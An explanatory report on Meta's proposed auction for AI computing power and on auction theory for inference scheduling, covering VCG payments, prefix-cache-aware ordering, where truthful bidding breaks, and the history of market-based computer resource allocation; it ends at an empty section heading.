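# Personal AI agents that bid for shared computing power

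## The proposal and the ideas needed to follow it

Providers of AI services often have more requests than their chips can handle, so they have to decide whose work runs first. One way is to hold an auction, in which people state what the service is worth to them and the highest bidders get the capacity. A personal agent, meaning AI software that acts for one individual with some freedom to choose how, could place those bids for them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, proposed an auction of this kind for the general public in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on Meta's website on 10 August 2026.

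Zuckerberg spends most of the roughly 6,500-word essay arguing that superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) is safer in everyone's hands than in a few. He describes the auction in one sentence, in the last of six bullet points about what Meta is building. He first promises free versions "accessible to billions of people". Those who want to pay for more compute, the capacity of chips to run AI models, will buy it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He promises that everyone will get "the lowest price possible for the intelligence and compute they're using" and that the capacity will go to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". Later in the essay, he justifies rationing on the grounds that compute will always be finite, so every use of it displaces another. Twelve days earlier he had told investors that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", according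 to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*.

He leaves out nearly everything an auction designer would ask about. He does not say what Meta would sell. Buyers might bid for an hour on a chip, for a quantity of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, which providers use to meter usage), or for a place nearer the front of the queue, and these call for rather different auctions. He gives no price rule, so winners might pay what they bid or something less. He also does not say who places the bids. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, also noted that these details were missing.

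Others have guessed at the missing details. MediaPost's column *How 'Inference Flip' And Zuckerberg's Dynamic Auction Work* likened the mechanism to a real-time stock exchange or an ad auction. On an exchange, many owners sell to many buyers, while in an ad auction one company sells its own space. Zuckerberg made neither comparison, though the second is tempting because Meta already sells advertising by auction.

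Meta has since begun selling a personal agent at fixed prices. Muse, launched on 8 September, has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that the subscriptions help to cover the compute costs of heavy users. The launch announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), does not mention an auction, which is still only a proposal in a sentence of an essay. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

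### Why an agent would do the bidding

Zuckerberg describes the personal agent in the first of his six bullet points and the auction in the last, and he never connects them. Meta's essay is compatible with people typing in their own bids, or with customers paying a flat subscription and never seeing the auction behind it. The idea that agents would bid for people is an inference, supported mostly by arithmetic.

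Muse launched with a free allowance of up to 100 million tokens a week, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. Suppose a heavy user buys another 100 million tokens a week, and the agent uses 20,000 tokens each time it calls a model, a figure chosen only for illustration. The paid tokens would cover 5,000 requests a week, or about one every two minutes, day and night. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) reports the input price of Muse Ember, a model that Meta sells to developers for repeated agent tasks. At that price, if all the tokens were input, each request would cost a fifth of a cent and the whole week about $10. Output costs five times as much per token, and input that the system has already stored costs far less. A user who took ten seconds to price each request would need almost 14 hours a week to manage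 a bill of about $10.

Muse also keeps working after its user closes the app, so much of its work is unsupervised. Asking for approval each time would not help, because people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, Meta's executives told Axios. Muse therefore asks before sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. A bid of a fraction of a cent seems lower-risk, although the cost of several thousand bids adds up.

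Keegan Harris, Siddharth Prasad and three colleagues designed the first auction for inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. In *Inference Auctions* (2026), they point out that a user typically has many requests and a single budget for all of them, so a sensible bid now depends on how much money will be left for later requests. They provide a program that adjusts the bids as the money runs down, but someone must first tell it how much each request is worth to the user.

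The arithmetic rules out a person deciding case by case, but the bidder doesn't have to be clever. Even a standing instruction such as "up to one cent while I'm waiting, nothing overnight" is a crude form of delegation.

### Values, bids and prices

Suppose a provider can serve one of two requests now and must leave the other for an hour. Dana wants a summary of a lease she is about to sign, and Omar wants his holiday photographs sorted. Dana would pay at most 10 cents to go first, and Omar at most 6. The most a user would pay for a service is their *value* for it. A *bid* is the value a user reports to the auction, which may differ from their actual value, so Dana could bid 10 cents, 7 or 50. In the auction that Harris and colleagues designed, for instance, a bid is the user's reported value for moving a request from the back of the queue to the front.

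*Welfare* is the total value, measured in money, that all users receive from an allocation. It is 10 cents if Dana goes first and 6 cents if Omar does. The price is not counted, because a payment only moves money from a user to the provider. Serving Dana first is the natural reading of Zuckerberg's phrase about what people collectively find most valuable if value is measured by willingness to pay, a measure many people do not accept.

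The provider cannot see anyone's value. It sees bids, and the price rule determines how far it can rely on them.

In a *first-price auction* the highest bidder wins and pays the amount of the bid. Dana gains nothing by bidding 10, since she would pay exactly what the service is worth to her. She should bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects of Omar. Say that each of them thinks the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 cents, and that Omar bids half of his. His bid then falls anywhere between 0 and 6 with equal likelihood. A bid of *b* from Dana (up to 6) wins with probability *b*/6 and leaves her with a gain of 10 − *b* when it does. Her expected gain is

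*b*(10 − *b*)/6,

which is largest at *b* = 5, half her value. Omar, doing the same sum, arrives at half of his, so neither has a reason to change. With *n* bidders in the same position the right fraction is (*n* − 1)/*n*: the more rivals, the closer to the truth.

That works as long as everyone guesses well. If Dana expects a quiet hour and bids 4, while Omar expects a busy one and bids 5, the photographs go first and welfare drops from 10 to 6. Under first-price bidding, the provider therefore ranks people partly by how well they forecast.

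A *second-price auction* removes the need to forecast. The highest bidder still wins but pays the highest losing bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that, in a single auction of this kind, bidders can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Economists call an auction with this property truthful, or incentive compatible.

The slot is worth 10 cents to Dana. If she bids 10 and Omar bids 6, she wins, pays 6 and comes out 4 cents ahead. The table shows what happens if she bids a different amount, and if Omar wants the slot more than she does and bids 13.

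| Dana's bid | Omar bids 6 | Omar bids 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | She loses and gains 0 | She loses and gains 0 |
| 10 (her true value) | She wins, pays 6 and gains 4 | She loses and gains 0 |
| 15 (too high) | She wins, pays 6 and gains 4 | She wins, pays 13 and loses 3 |

Bidding too low never lowers Dana's price, because Omar's bid sets it. It can only lose her a slot she would gladly have bought at 6. Bidding too high changes the outcome only when Omar's bid lies between her value and her own bid, and then she pays more than the slot is worth to her. Dana wants to win whenever the price is below 10 and lose whenever it is above, and a bid of 10 does that even if she knows nothing about Omar. The same reasoning holds for any numbers.

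Under the assumptions above, the provider expects the same revenue from either auction. The second-price auction may charge 6 to someone who would have paid 10, but bidders in a first-price auction bid less than they are willing to pay, and the two effects cancel. Dana wins the first-price auction with probability 5/6 and pays 5. She wins the second-price auction with the same probability. When she wins, Omar's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so she pays 5 on average. The second-price auction also gives the provider honest bids.

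The 6 cents that Dana pays is the least she could have bid and still matched Omar, which could be what "the lowest price possible" means. It is also what Omar loses because Dana is there. This second interpretation matters more for computing, because a rule that charges each user for what the others lose still makes sense when hundreds of requests compete at once and there is no single "second" bid.

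Vickrey's result covers only a single sale to bidders who care only about their own value minus the price. If Dana has 6 cents for the whole day and a request worth 20 cents to her in the afternoon, bidding truthfully in the morning is a mistake, because she wins, pays 6 cents and has nothing left. The result also assumes that bidders act separately and that the auctioneer is honest. If Omar agrees to bid zero today in return for the same favour tomorrow, Dana pays nothing. A provider that slipped in an invented bid of 9 cents would collect 9 cents from Dana, who sees only the price.

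### Users, agents and bidders

The *user* is the person whose money the agent spends and whose purposes it is meant to serve. Economists call this person the principal, and have long studied what goes wrong when someone with different information or incentives acts on a principal's behalf. The *personal agent* is the software that acts for the user. The *bidder agent* turns the user's values and budget into bids, and can be part of the personal agent or a separate program.

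A personal agent and a bidder agent can be very different pieces of software. A personal agent like Muse runs on a large language model and handles emails, bookings and purchases. The bidder agent that Harris and colleagues describe contains no language model. It multiplies every value by one number, and lowers that number when spending runs ahead of plan. A user could have a personal agent from one company and a bidder from another, or the firm that runs the auction could supply both.

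Agents that spend money are already in use. Wang's agent buys him tea every week from small farms in Taiwan and Japan, as he told Cheeky Pint in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Wang can judge the tea by tasting it, but an agent that buys compute uses it in its own work, so its user may have little idea whether a request that cost twice as much produced a better result.

Writing on "agents" and "auctions" often conflates arrangements that have little in common. An agent that bids for its user is a buyer, so it reports a value and tries to get a low price. When agents sell their services instead, a user might post a job, receive offers to do it for 4, 5 and 7 cents, and choose the cheapest. This is a reverse auction, in which each bid reports a cost and the lowest wins. (In the second-price version, the winner would receive 5 cents.) Harris and colleagues mention a proposal by Velasco and others to have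 model providers compete in this way. Muse can also help its user sell a car, but it is then selling the user's property and still acting for the user.

A scheduler inside a firm faces a different problem. A company with a thousand software agents and a fixed number of chips has to decide which agent runs when, and it may well attach prices or priorities to the tasks. But the company owns all the agents and pays for everything. If the scheduler gives an agent too little computing power, the company has made an engineering mistake, but no customer has lost out to another. Truthful bidding is a problem in the auction because Dana and Omar are different people spending their own money, and each could gain by bidding untruthfully.

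Zuckerberg's sentence therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the auction can rank real requests by value without slowing the machines down, and do so better than a fixed price would. Harris and colleagues have made a start with a design and experiments on a single server. The second is whether the agent serves its user. PPC Land asked whose goals govern when a consumer's agent meets an advertising system that works for Meta and its advertisers, and the same doubt applies to an agent that buys compute from the company that built it. The third is what happens when many agents bid at once, some running on the same model and all meeting again in the next auction a moment later. Vickrey's argument concerns a single sale among strangers, whereas Zuckerberg expects billions of people to have agents within five years.

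## How an auction can decide whose request is served first

The idea of selling places in a queue dates back to at least 1967, when Leonard Kleinrock published an analysis of "optimum bribing for queue position". In most queues the seller can put the highest bidder first, because each customer takes just as long to serve whoever came before. But a request to a language model takes far less work if the machine has just handled a similar one, so following the order of the bids exactly can slow everybody down, including the highest bidders. Harris and colleagues designed their auction to address this problem.

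### Why similar requests should go together

A language model first processes the prompt, storing intermediate results for every token in the chip's memory, and then uses those results to write the answer one token at a time. The results for a stretch of text depend only on that text and what precedes it, so prompts that open with the same words can share the stored results for that opening. This store is called the prefix cache. Shared openings are common and often long because everyone who uses a given app sends the same hidden instructions, and an agent usually resends the whole history of its task with each new step. In the workloads that Harris and colleagues assembled, 60 to 97 percent of the prompt tokens were shared.

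The memory fills up quickly, though. Suppose eight people ask about one long article, eight others ask about another, and the memory can hold only one article at a time. If the machine answers all the questions about one article before turning to the other, it processes each article once. If it alternates between them, it has to process an article for every question, or 16 times in total.

SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, keeps track of shared openings with a *radix tree*. Each request is a path from the root to a leaf, and requests that start with the same text share a path until their texts diverge. When memory runs short, the program deletes the leaf that has gone unused for longest, so a shared opening stays in memory as long as any text that continues it does. In their paper on the program, *SGLang* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues proved that a batch of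 requests makes the best possible use of the cache if the machine visits the tree *depth first*, finishing everything on one branch before starting the next, as long as the memory can hold the longest single request.

In depth-first order, all the requests that share an opening run consecutively, so the machine never needs that opening again once they finish. A more recent paper, *Prefix Sharing Is a Sorting Problem* (2026), proves that in this order a cache with room for one request does as well as an unlimited one. In the paper's test with 2,921 queries, its method of arranging prompts reduced processing by 31.7 percent. When the queries ran in order of arrival, the full saving required a cache that could hold more than about a thousand requests, and a cache with room for just one request saved only 3 percent.

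Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that if the system always serves whichever request fits the cache best, a request with an unusual opening may wait indefinitely while better-matched ones keep arriving. Harris and colleagues group waiting requests into batches and order each batch separately. In their experiments, the queue sent out each batch in full before starting the next, so a request could fall no further than the end of its batch. Their auction does not decide which requests enter a batch.

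### Ordering the branches by average bid

Serving requests purely in order of bid makes the cache much less effective, because high bids are scattered across the tree. The machine would serve the most urgent question about one article, switch to another article for the next most urgent, and return to the first for the third. Harris and colleagues therefore let the bids decide only which branch goes first at each fork. Four requests in two pairs can be served in 24 orders, 8 of which are depth-first, and the auction picks the best of those 8.

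"Best" requires a measure of how much a place in the queue is worth. A request's *priority* is the share of the other requests that stand behind it:

priority = (number of requests behind it) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the size of the batch. The front of the queue has priority 1 and the back has priority 0. A bid covers the whole move from back to front, and the auction assumes that value rises in a straight line in between, so a user with a bid of 9 cents gets 6 cents' worth of service from a priority of 2/3. Welfare is the sum of value times priority over all requests.

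Now take two branches that meet at the same fork. Branch *c* has *N*(*c*) requests with bids that add up to *F*(*c*), and branch *d* has *N*(*d*) requests with bids that add up to *F*(*d*). If *c* goes first, each of its requests has *N*(*d*) more requests behind it, which contributes *N*(*d*)*F*(*c*)/(*n* − 1) to welfare. If *d* goes first, the contribution is *N*(*c*)*F*(*d*)/(*n* − 1). So *c* should go first whenever

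*F*(*c*)/*N*(*c*) ≥ *F*(*d*)/*N*(*d*),

that is, whenever its average bid is at least as high. The total would be the wrong yardstick, because a branch with many requests also keeps the others waiting longer. Choices at different forks don't interfere with each other, so applying the rule at every fork gives the best depth-first order for the whole batch.

To illustrate the rule with numbers invented for this report, suppose four users send one request each. A1 and A2 ask about the same article, and going to the front is worth 10 cents to A1 and 2 cents to A2. B1 and B2 ask about a different article, and going to the front is worth 7 cents to B1 and 6 cents to B2. All four bid what going to the front is worth to them. The B branch goes first because its average bid is 6.5 cents, compared with 6 cents for the A branch. Within each branch, the higher bid goes first. The last column gives the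 payments, which the next subsection derives.

| Place | Request | Value of going to the front | Priority | Value received | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | 7 | 1 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | B2 | 6 | 2/3 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| 3 | A1 | 10 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A1, the highest bidder, is served third because it shares an opening with A2, whose user hardly cares about speed and whose low bid lowers the pair's priority. A user in A1's position would want to leave the branch, perhaps by rewording the prompt, and the payments do not prevent this kind of gaming. Welfare is 14.33 cents. Serving requests strictly in bid order (A1, B1, B2, A2) would raise it to 16.67 cents, but the machine would then have to switch from the A article to B and back to A at the end.

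So the depth-first rule lowers welfare by 14 percent here, and it can never lower it by more than half. This is because reversing any depth-first order gives another depth-first order. A request with priority 0.8 in one has priority 0.2 in the other, so its two priorities add up to 1, and the welfare of the two orders together equals the sum of everyone's values. At least one of the two orders must reach half that sum, and no order of any kind can exceed the whole sum, since no priority exceeds 1.

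Depth-first order can in principle lose close to half the welfare that pure bid order achieves. For example, ten branches might each contain one urgent request worth 1 cent and a great many requests worth nothing. Pure bid order serves the ten urgent requests first, for a welfare of nearly 10 cents. Depth-first order has to finish each branch before it reaches the next urgent request, so the ten are spaced evenly through the queue and welfare is about 5.5 cents. The loss is small when urgent requests share openings, and large when each one is in a branch full of requests that can wait.

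### What each user pays

The auction charges VCG payments, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Each user pays the loss that the user's bids impose on everyone else, just as Dana's 6 cents in the second-price auction equalled what Omar lost. Let *σ* be the order the auction chooses from all the bids, and *σ*⁰ the order it would choose if user *i*'s bids were all zero. Let *W*₋ᵢ be the welfare of everyone except *i*, going by their bids. Then user *i* pays

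*p*ᵢ = *W*₋ᵢ(*σ*⁰) − *W*₋ᵢ(*σ*).

If B1 had bid zero, the B branch would have averaged 3 and gone last, and the order would have been A1, A2, B2, B1. The other three users would have received 10 + 1.33 + 2 = 13.33 cents. They actually receive 4 + 3.33 + 0 = 7.33 cents, so B1 pays the difference of 6 cents. Of that, 2 cents is for going ahead of B2 within the branch and 4 cents is for moving the whole branch ahead of the A pair. A1's bid only moves A1 one place ahead of A2, so A1 pays 0.67 cents. A2 pays nothing because its bid doesn't change the order.

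Nobody can gain by misreporting, for a reason that the formula makes visible. What user *i* keeps after paying is

*v*ᵢ(*σ*) + *W*₋ᵢ(*σ*) − *W*₋ᵢ(*σ*⁰),

where *v*ᵢ(*σ*) is the true value of the user's place in the queue. The last term does not depend on the user's own bid. The first two add up to total welfare, with the user's true value counted in. If the user bids truthfully, the auction picks the depth-first order that makes exactly this sum as large as possible, so no other bid can lead to a better result.

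A1 has the most obvious reason to bid dishonestly. To put the A branch first, A1 would have to bid more than 11 cents, raising the branch's average above 6.5 cents. A1 would come first and receive the full 10 cents of value, but would pay 8 cents because the two B users would move to the back. That would leave A1 with 2 cents, less than the 2.67 cents A1 keeps by bidding honestly and coming third.

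That conclusion depends on the straight-line relationship between rank and value. Suppose A1 needs the answer at once, so any place but the first is worthless. A bid of 10 then buys a useless third place for 0.67 cents, while a bid of 12 buys first place for 8 cents and leaves a gain of 2 cents. A1 does better by overbidding because a single number can't describe its preferences. Harris and colleagues chose the straight line to keep bidding simple and list richer preferences about delay as future work. But deadlines are not unusual. Someone waiting for a spoken reply cares a lot about the first few seconds and little about the difference between five minutes and six.

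To calculate a user's VCG payment in a queue, the auction should set the user's bids to zero and leave their requests in place. Textbooks often describe the payment as what the others lose because the user is present, which suggests removing the user altogether, but in a queue this gives the wrong payment. If A2 is removed from the example, three requests remain, with priorities 1, 1/2 and 0. A1 now has a branch to itself with an average of 10, so the order is A1, B1, B2, and the three users receive 10 + 3.5 + 0 = 13.5 cents. With A2 present they receive 14.33 cents, so the provider would have to pay A2 0.83 cents. Harris and colleagues show that under such a rule the provider would owe money to everyone who bid zero, which would invite people to fill the queue with empty requests. The others' apparent gain from A2's presence isn't real. Priority is a share of the batch, so a longer queue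 raises the priority of requests near the front without serving them any sooner. Setting the bids to zero avoids this problem because it compares two orders of the same requests, all of which the provider has to serve anyway.

Computing the payments is quick. The obvious method reruns the whole auction once for every user, but Harris and colleagues found a shortcut. Setting a bid to zero can only push back the branches on the path from that request to the root, so the program only needs to check which neighbours overtake at each fork. For 1,024 requests, the shortcut took 34 milliseconds and the obvious method took 370, while serving the requests took minutes.

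### What the provider earns

This auction also earns the seller the most of any truthful auction that chooses the welfare-maximising order and never leaves an honest bidder worse off. The result goes back to *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998), which showed that if two truthful auctions always choose the same outcome, a bidder's expected gain after payment can differ between them only by a fixed amount. The seller can therefore raise more money only by adding a constant to everyone's bill, up to the point where people with nothing to gain would rather stay away. In the queue, a user who bids zero already gains nothing by bidding and pays nothing, so any increase would leave that user worse off.

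The comparison covers only auctions that maximise welfare. A seller who cares mainly about money could, for example, set a reserve price, a minimum below which it does not sell. If Dana's and Omar's values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 cents, a plain second-price auction earns 4 cents on average. A reserve of 6 cents raises that to 5 cents, but a quarter of the time both value the slot below 6 cents, and it goes unused.

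VCG revenue can also be very low. If only one user in a batch of compute requests cares about speed, that user goes first and pays nothing, because nobody else loses anything they value. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm wrote in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) that low revenue is why the mechanism is "nearly never used in practice". The same three researchers had called it "generally highly suboptimal" on revenue in *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information* (2023). Siddharth Prasad is also one of the designers of the inference auction.

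A seller who knows something about its customers can earn more while keeping the auction truthful. Prasad and colleagues give an example with two items and a bidder whom the ordinary VCG rule charges $1. If the seller already knows that this bidder wants exactly one of the items and values it at $4 or more, the seller can charge $4, and the bidder still has no reason to lie. A company that runs both the auction and the personal agents would know a lot about what its customers are willing to pay.

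### What happened on a real server

Harris and colleagues tested the auction on a single Nvidia H100 chip running a model with 32 billion parameters. They filled a queue with 1,024 requests and compared the average-bid order with three others: depth-first order that ignores bids, pure bid order, and order of arrival. The prompts came from existing collections of questions and agent logs. A program drew the value of each request at random from a distribution in which a few requests are worth far more than the rest, and every simulated user bid truthfully. The experiments therefore test how the system handles bids but don't show how people would bid.

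When the values of requests were independent of one another, average-bid order produced 12 to 18.6 percent more welfare than the depth-first order that ignores bids. It used the cache equally well and was just as fast. It reached about 80 percent of the welfare of pure bid order, above the guaranteed half. Pure bid order used the cache less well, and how much less depended on the shape of the tree. The table gives results for the full queue of 1,024 requests. The slowdown is based on the average wait for the first token of an answer, except in the top row, where it is based on the time to finish the queue.

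| Workload | Prompt tokens found in cache, average-bid order | Prompt tokens found in cache, pure bid order | Slowdown under pure bid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions, half of them in groups with a long shared opening | 60% | 23% | 1.9 times |
| Logged steps of coding agents | 75% | 48% | 2.4 times |
| Branching lines of reasoning, each about a long article | 96% | 20% | 12 times |
| Branching lines of reasoning, short prompts | 79% | 81% | none |

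The short prompts all fitted in the cache at once, so grouping them gained nothing, and the depth-first rule still reduced welfare by about 20 percent. A provider with plenty of memory and short prompts would do better to sort requests by bid.

With the long articles, the average wait was 46 seconds in average-bid order and 559 seconds in pure bid order. The 20 percent welfare gap does not reflect this difference, because the welfare measure counts places in the queue, not seconds. If the machine worked at a steady pace, everyone behind roughly the first 85 of the 1,024 users in the pure bid queue would wait longer than the last user in the average-bid queue. Pure bid order probably means a much longer wait for nearly everybody in that workload, and its lead in welfare mostly reflects how welfare is defined.

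The largest gain came when the researchers set every bid to zero except those from one group of 32 to 58 requests that shared an opening. An order that ignores bids puts this group halfway down the queue on average, and so collects about half its value. Average-bid order puts the group first and collects nearly all its value, an improvement of about 100 percent. Pure bid order did no better, because the highest bidders were already grouped together. Harris and colleagues suggest that this may be the most realistic case, since most users might never bid. It would also raise little revenue. If a single user owned the whole group, that user would pay nothing.

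In less extreme patterns too, the best depth-first order rose from 83 to 91 percent of the welfare of pure bid order on the mixed questions as the values within a group became more alike. This is encouraging for personal agents, because one agent's requests tend to share both a history and an owner. However, the agent logs are a weaker test than they look, because the researchers queued all the steps of each task at once. A live agent usually has to wait for one answer before it can send the next request, so its steps would seldom be in the same batch.

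The auction also helps more when batches are larger. It improved welfare over the order that ignores bids by 1 percent with 32 requests in a batch, where there was little to rearrange, and by 12 percent with 1,024. Collecting a large batch takes time, so this kind of auction is better suited to busy periods, when requests would have to wait anyway. When requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, raising the batch size from 64 to 512 increased the average wait only from 150 to 160 seconds. When the server could keep up, the same change increased the wait from 45 to 328 seconds.

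### Where truthful bidding breaks

The argument for truthfulness holds only if the auction finds the best order among those it allows. Harris and colleagues can guarantee this because averaging the bids at each fork gives the exact optimum. Many allocation problems, however, are too hard to solve exactly in the time available. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, proved that for broad classes of problems, an auction that charges VCG payments but only approximates the best outcome is not truthful. A designer may limit the outcomes under consideration, as the depth-first rule does, but "within this range perfect optimization is needed".

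What a user keeps still equals total welfare minus something outside the user's control, so the user gains by raising total welfare. If the auction fails to maximise welfare, a user who can see a better outcome has an incentive to steer the auction towards it by lying.

In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by simulating AI agents that buy services made up of several computing steps. A service that reports traffic accidents, for instance, might need one step that processes camera images and another that runs a model in a data centre. Each step has limited capacity, and several services may depend on it. The simulated auction accepted tasks *greedily*, going down the list from the highest value and taking each task that still fitted.

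Greedy acceptance finds the best allocation if every two steps feed sets of services that are either separate or one inside the other. It can fail when two sets *cross*, meaning that they overlap but neither contains the other. The simulated network had such a crossing, because one step fed services 1 and 2 and another fed services 2 and 3.

A simplified version (again invented here) shows how greedy acceptance can lower welfare and reward lying. Each of the two steps can handle one task. Ann wants service 1 and values it at 7 cents, Ben wants service 2 and values it at 10, and Cleo wants service 3 and values it at 6. Greedy acceptance takes Ben first. His task uses both steps, so welfare is 10, although serving Ann and Cleo instead would have produced 13. Ben's VCG payment is the value the others lose, so he pays 13 cents for a service he values at 10. He would have done better to bid 5,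 lose and pay nothing. Ann could also gain by lying. If she bids 11, she and Cleo both win, and she pays 4 cents, which is the 10 that Ben would have had minus the 6 that Cleo now gets. Both lies lead to the better allocation.

Lovén and colleagues let one simulated agent at a time search through a set of possible misreports while the rest stayed truthful. On the crossing network, with 90 agents and full capacity, the most profitable lie by any agent in any of 30 rounds gained an average of 0.151 in the simulation's units of value over ten repetitions, with a 95 percent interval from 0.057 to 0.245. The largest gain was 0.364. These are worst cases, and a typical agent stood to gain much less. In a separate test, scaling all of an agent's values up or down by a fixed percentage lowered the average agent's result on every network.

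The researchers tested 20 combinations of agent count and capacity. On the crossing network, agents gained from lying in 13 of them, which were exactly the combinations where greedy acceptance sometimes missed the best allocation. On two networks without a crossing, they never gained from lying. Lying could help even when the misses were small. In the main experiment on the crossing network at high load, greedy acceptance fell short in 14.7 percent of rounds, but even the worst round reached 95 percent of the best possible welfare.

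Crossings can arise without anyone designing them. The researchers recorded a working agent that made a plan, called two tools in parallel and combined the results. Its steps did not cross, but a crossing appeared when the researchers joined two such recordings at a tool that both used. A rule can also create a crossing, as a joint usage limit on two services in different organisations did in a network that had none.

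One solution is for an intermediary to reserve capacity on the tangled steps and sell it as a simple package, so that bidders don't have to deal with the crossing. In the simulations, this made greedy acceptance exact again on the capacity the intermediary offered, but the market accepted about 18 fewer tasks per round, out of roughly 92. Nisan and Ronen proposed instead that users bid truthfully and have the option to submit an appeal, which suggests alternative bids for the algorithm to try. The auction adopts the resulting allocation only if it increases total welfare as measured by the original bids. Ben could then point out the better allocation without lying about his value.

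The inference auction avoids these problems when it serves requests for one model on one machine, the only case Harris and colleagues analyse. A large provider has thousands of machines, each with different text in its cache, and must decide where to send each request as well as when to serve it. Harris and colleagues leave that joint problem to future work. If a provider can solve it only approximately, VCG payments alone will no longer guarantee that bidding honestly is the best strategy.

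## Auctions compared with fixed prices and quotas

Providers can ration computing power by auction, but they have mostly preferred simpler methods. They can post a price in advance and serve whoever pays it. They can also give each user a quota (a fixed allowance) or serve requests in order of arrival.

Quotas, fixed prices and auctions divide the work differently between the provider and users. A provider that sets quotas has to judge how much each user deserves, and a user who has an urgent job after using up their allowance has to wait. A provider that posts a price has to forecast demand, while users only have to decide whether the service is worth that price. In an auction, the provider doesn't need a forecast, but users have to decide how much the service is worth to them, and they don't know beforehand what they will pay.

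What an auction gains in return depends on how predictable demand is. Suppose again that Dana and Omar want the same slot and that each of their values is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 cents. If the provider serves whoever comes first, welfare averages 6 cents. An auction serves whoever values the slot more, for an average of 8. If the provider posts a price of *p* cents and serves the first person willing to pay it, the average is

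(1 − (*p*/12)²) × (12 + *p*)/2.

The first factor is the chance that at least one of them will pay, and the second is the average value that someone willing to pay places on the computing power. The best price is 4 cents, which gives an expected value of 7.1 cents and achieves a little over half of the auction's improvement over the queue.

With many users, a well-chosen fixed price works almost as well as an auction. If 1,000 people like Dana and Omar compete for 500 slots, the right price is 6 cents, and about two times in three, between 484 and 516 of them will be willing to pay it. An auction is worth the trouble mainly when there are few users or when demand changes faster than the provider can adjust the price.

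*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a 2005 paper, argues in general terms that a fixed price does worse the more demand varies. It also reports a simulation of sharing without prices, in which ten users told a processor how important each of their jobs was. When users were honest, the total benefit stayed high even under heavy load. When everyone gave every job top priority, the benefit fell to zero once the processor was overloaded, because it divided its time among jobs that all missed their deadlines. Giving users a steady income of credits to bid with restored the benefit to the level reached with honest users. The collapse was partly due to how this processor split its time. A stricter scheduler that dropped jobs that could not meet their deadlines would have done better, but users would still have had an incentive to exaggerate.

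### Markets inside shared computers

People have tried such markets since the 1960s. Ivan Sutherland described the earliest well-known one in 1968. Users at Harvard bid by hand for blocks of time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one person at a time. They paid in an artificial currency, and users with more important projects received more of it. According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011), users learned over time to bid properly.

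The idea did not spread. Machines that many people could use at once became common, and their users were mostly coworkers under a single management. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that pricing schemes were too complex for the benefit they brought in these settings, and that researchers turned to keeping the machines busy instead.

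In *Markets and Computation*, published twenty years after Sutherland's work, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed putting the market inside the computer. Programs would rent processor time and memory from the owners of those resources and charge one another for services. Simple programs would rely on "business agents", forerunners of the bidder agent, to bargain for them. In a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller (1988) designed an auction for processor time. A program waiting for the processor cannot raise its own bid, because it would need the processor to do that. They therefore put bids on "escalators" that rise at a fixed rate, so that every bid eventually wins. The winner pays the second-highest bid.

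If every program's bid starts at zero and rises at the same rate, the program that has waited longest wins, so the programs take turns. An auction among personal agents with identical settings would give the same result as a queue, but with more bookkeeping.

Miller and Drexler knew of no working system of the kind. They suggested this was because programmers who trusted one another could coordinate without prices, and because the accounting for small transactions would cost more than it saved. Miller and Drexler also wanted software companies to charge by use, not by copy. AI providers now do this by charging per token, though at posted prices.

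Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built Spawn, a market that sold time on idle workstations through sealed second-price auctions, usually in one-minute slices. Programs bid on behalf of researchers who had large simulations to run. Overhead reduced the machines' speed by about 10 percent, and users received computing time roughly in proportion to their funds.

Its prices were less satisfactory. In a test with three bidders who received $1, $2 and $3 before each auction, the price averaged $6, their combined income, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. The money had no use outside the system, so programs bid whatever they had saved, and each winner's savings then dropped. Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding does not apply here, because it depends on bidders valuing the money they keep. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that it would be better to replace the auction by dividing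 each machine's time in proportion to income, which gives about the same shares without the swings. *Tycoon*, a 2004 system, divided its machines in proportion to users' bids in much the same way.

*Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1998) describes something closer to a personal agent, a program that travelled between computers on a user's behalf and carried electronic cash to pay for processor time, memory and even screen space. A program that ran out of money could no longer run, although the researchers hoped that host machines would have "enough charity" to send it home. In the prototype, a person set the prices. The second-price auctions ran only in simulation, with eight clients and one server. Waits rose steeply as spending fell, and the client that spent the least stopped buying after a few purchases. The researchers suspected that in a real system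 the seller would need to adjust prices in quiet times and hold auctions when demand overwhelmed supply.

### Why the markets did not catch on

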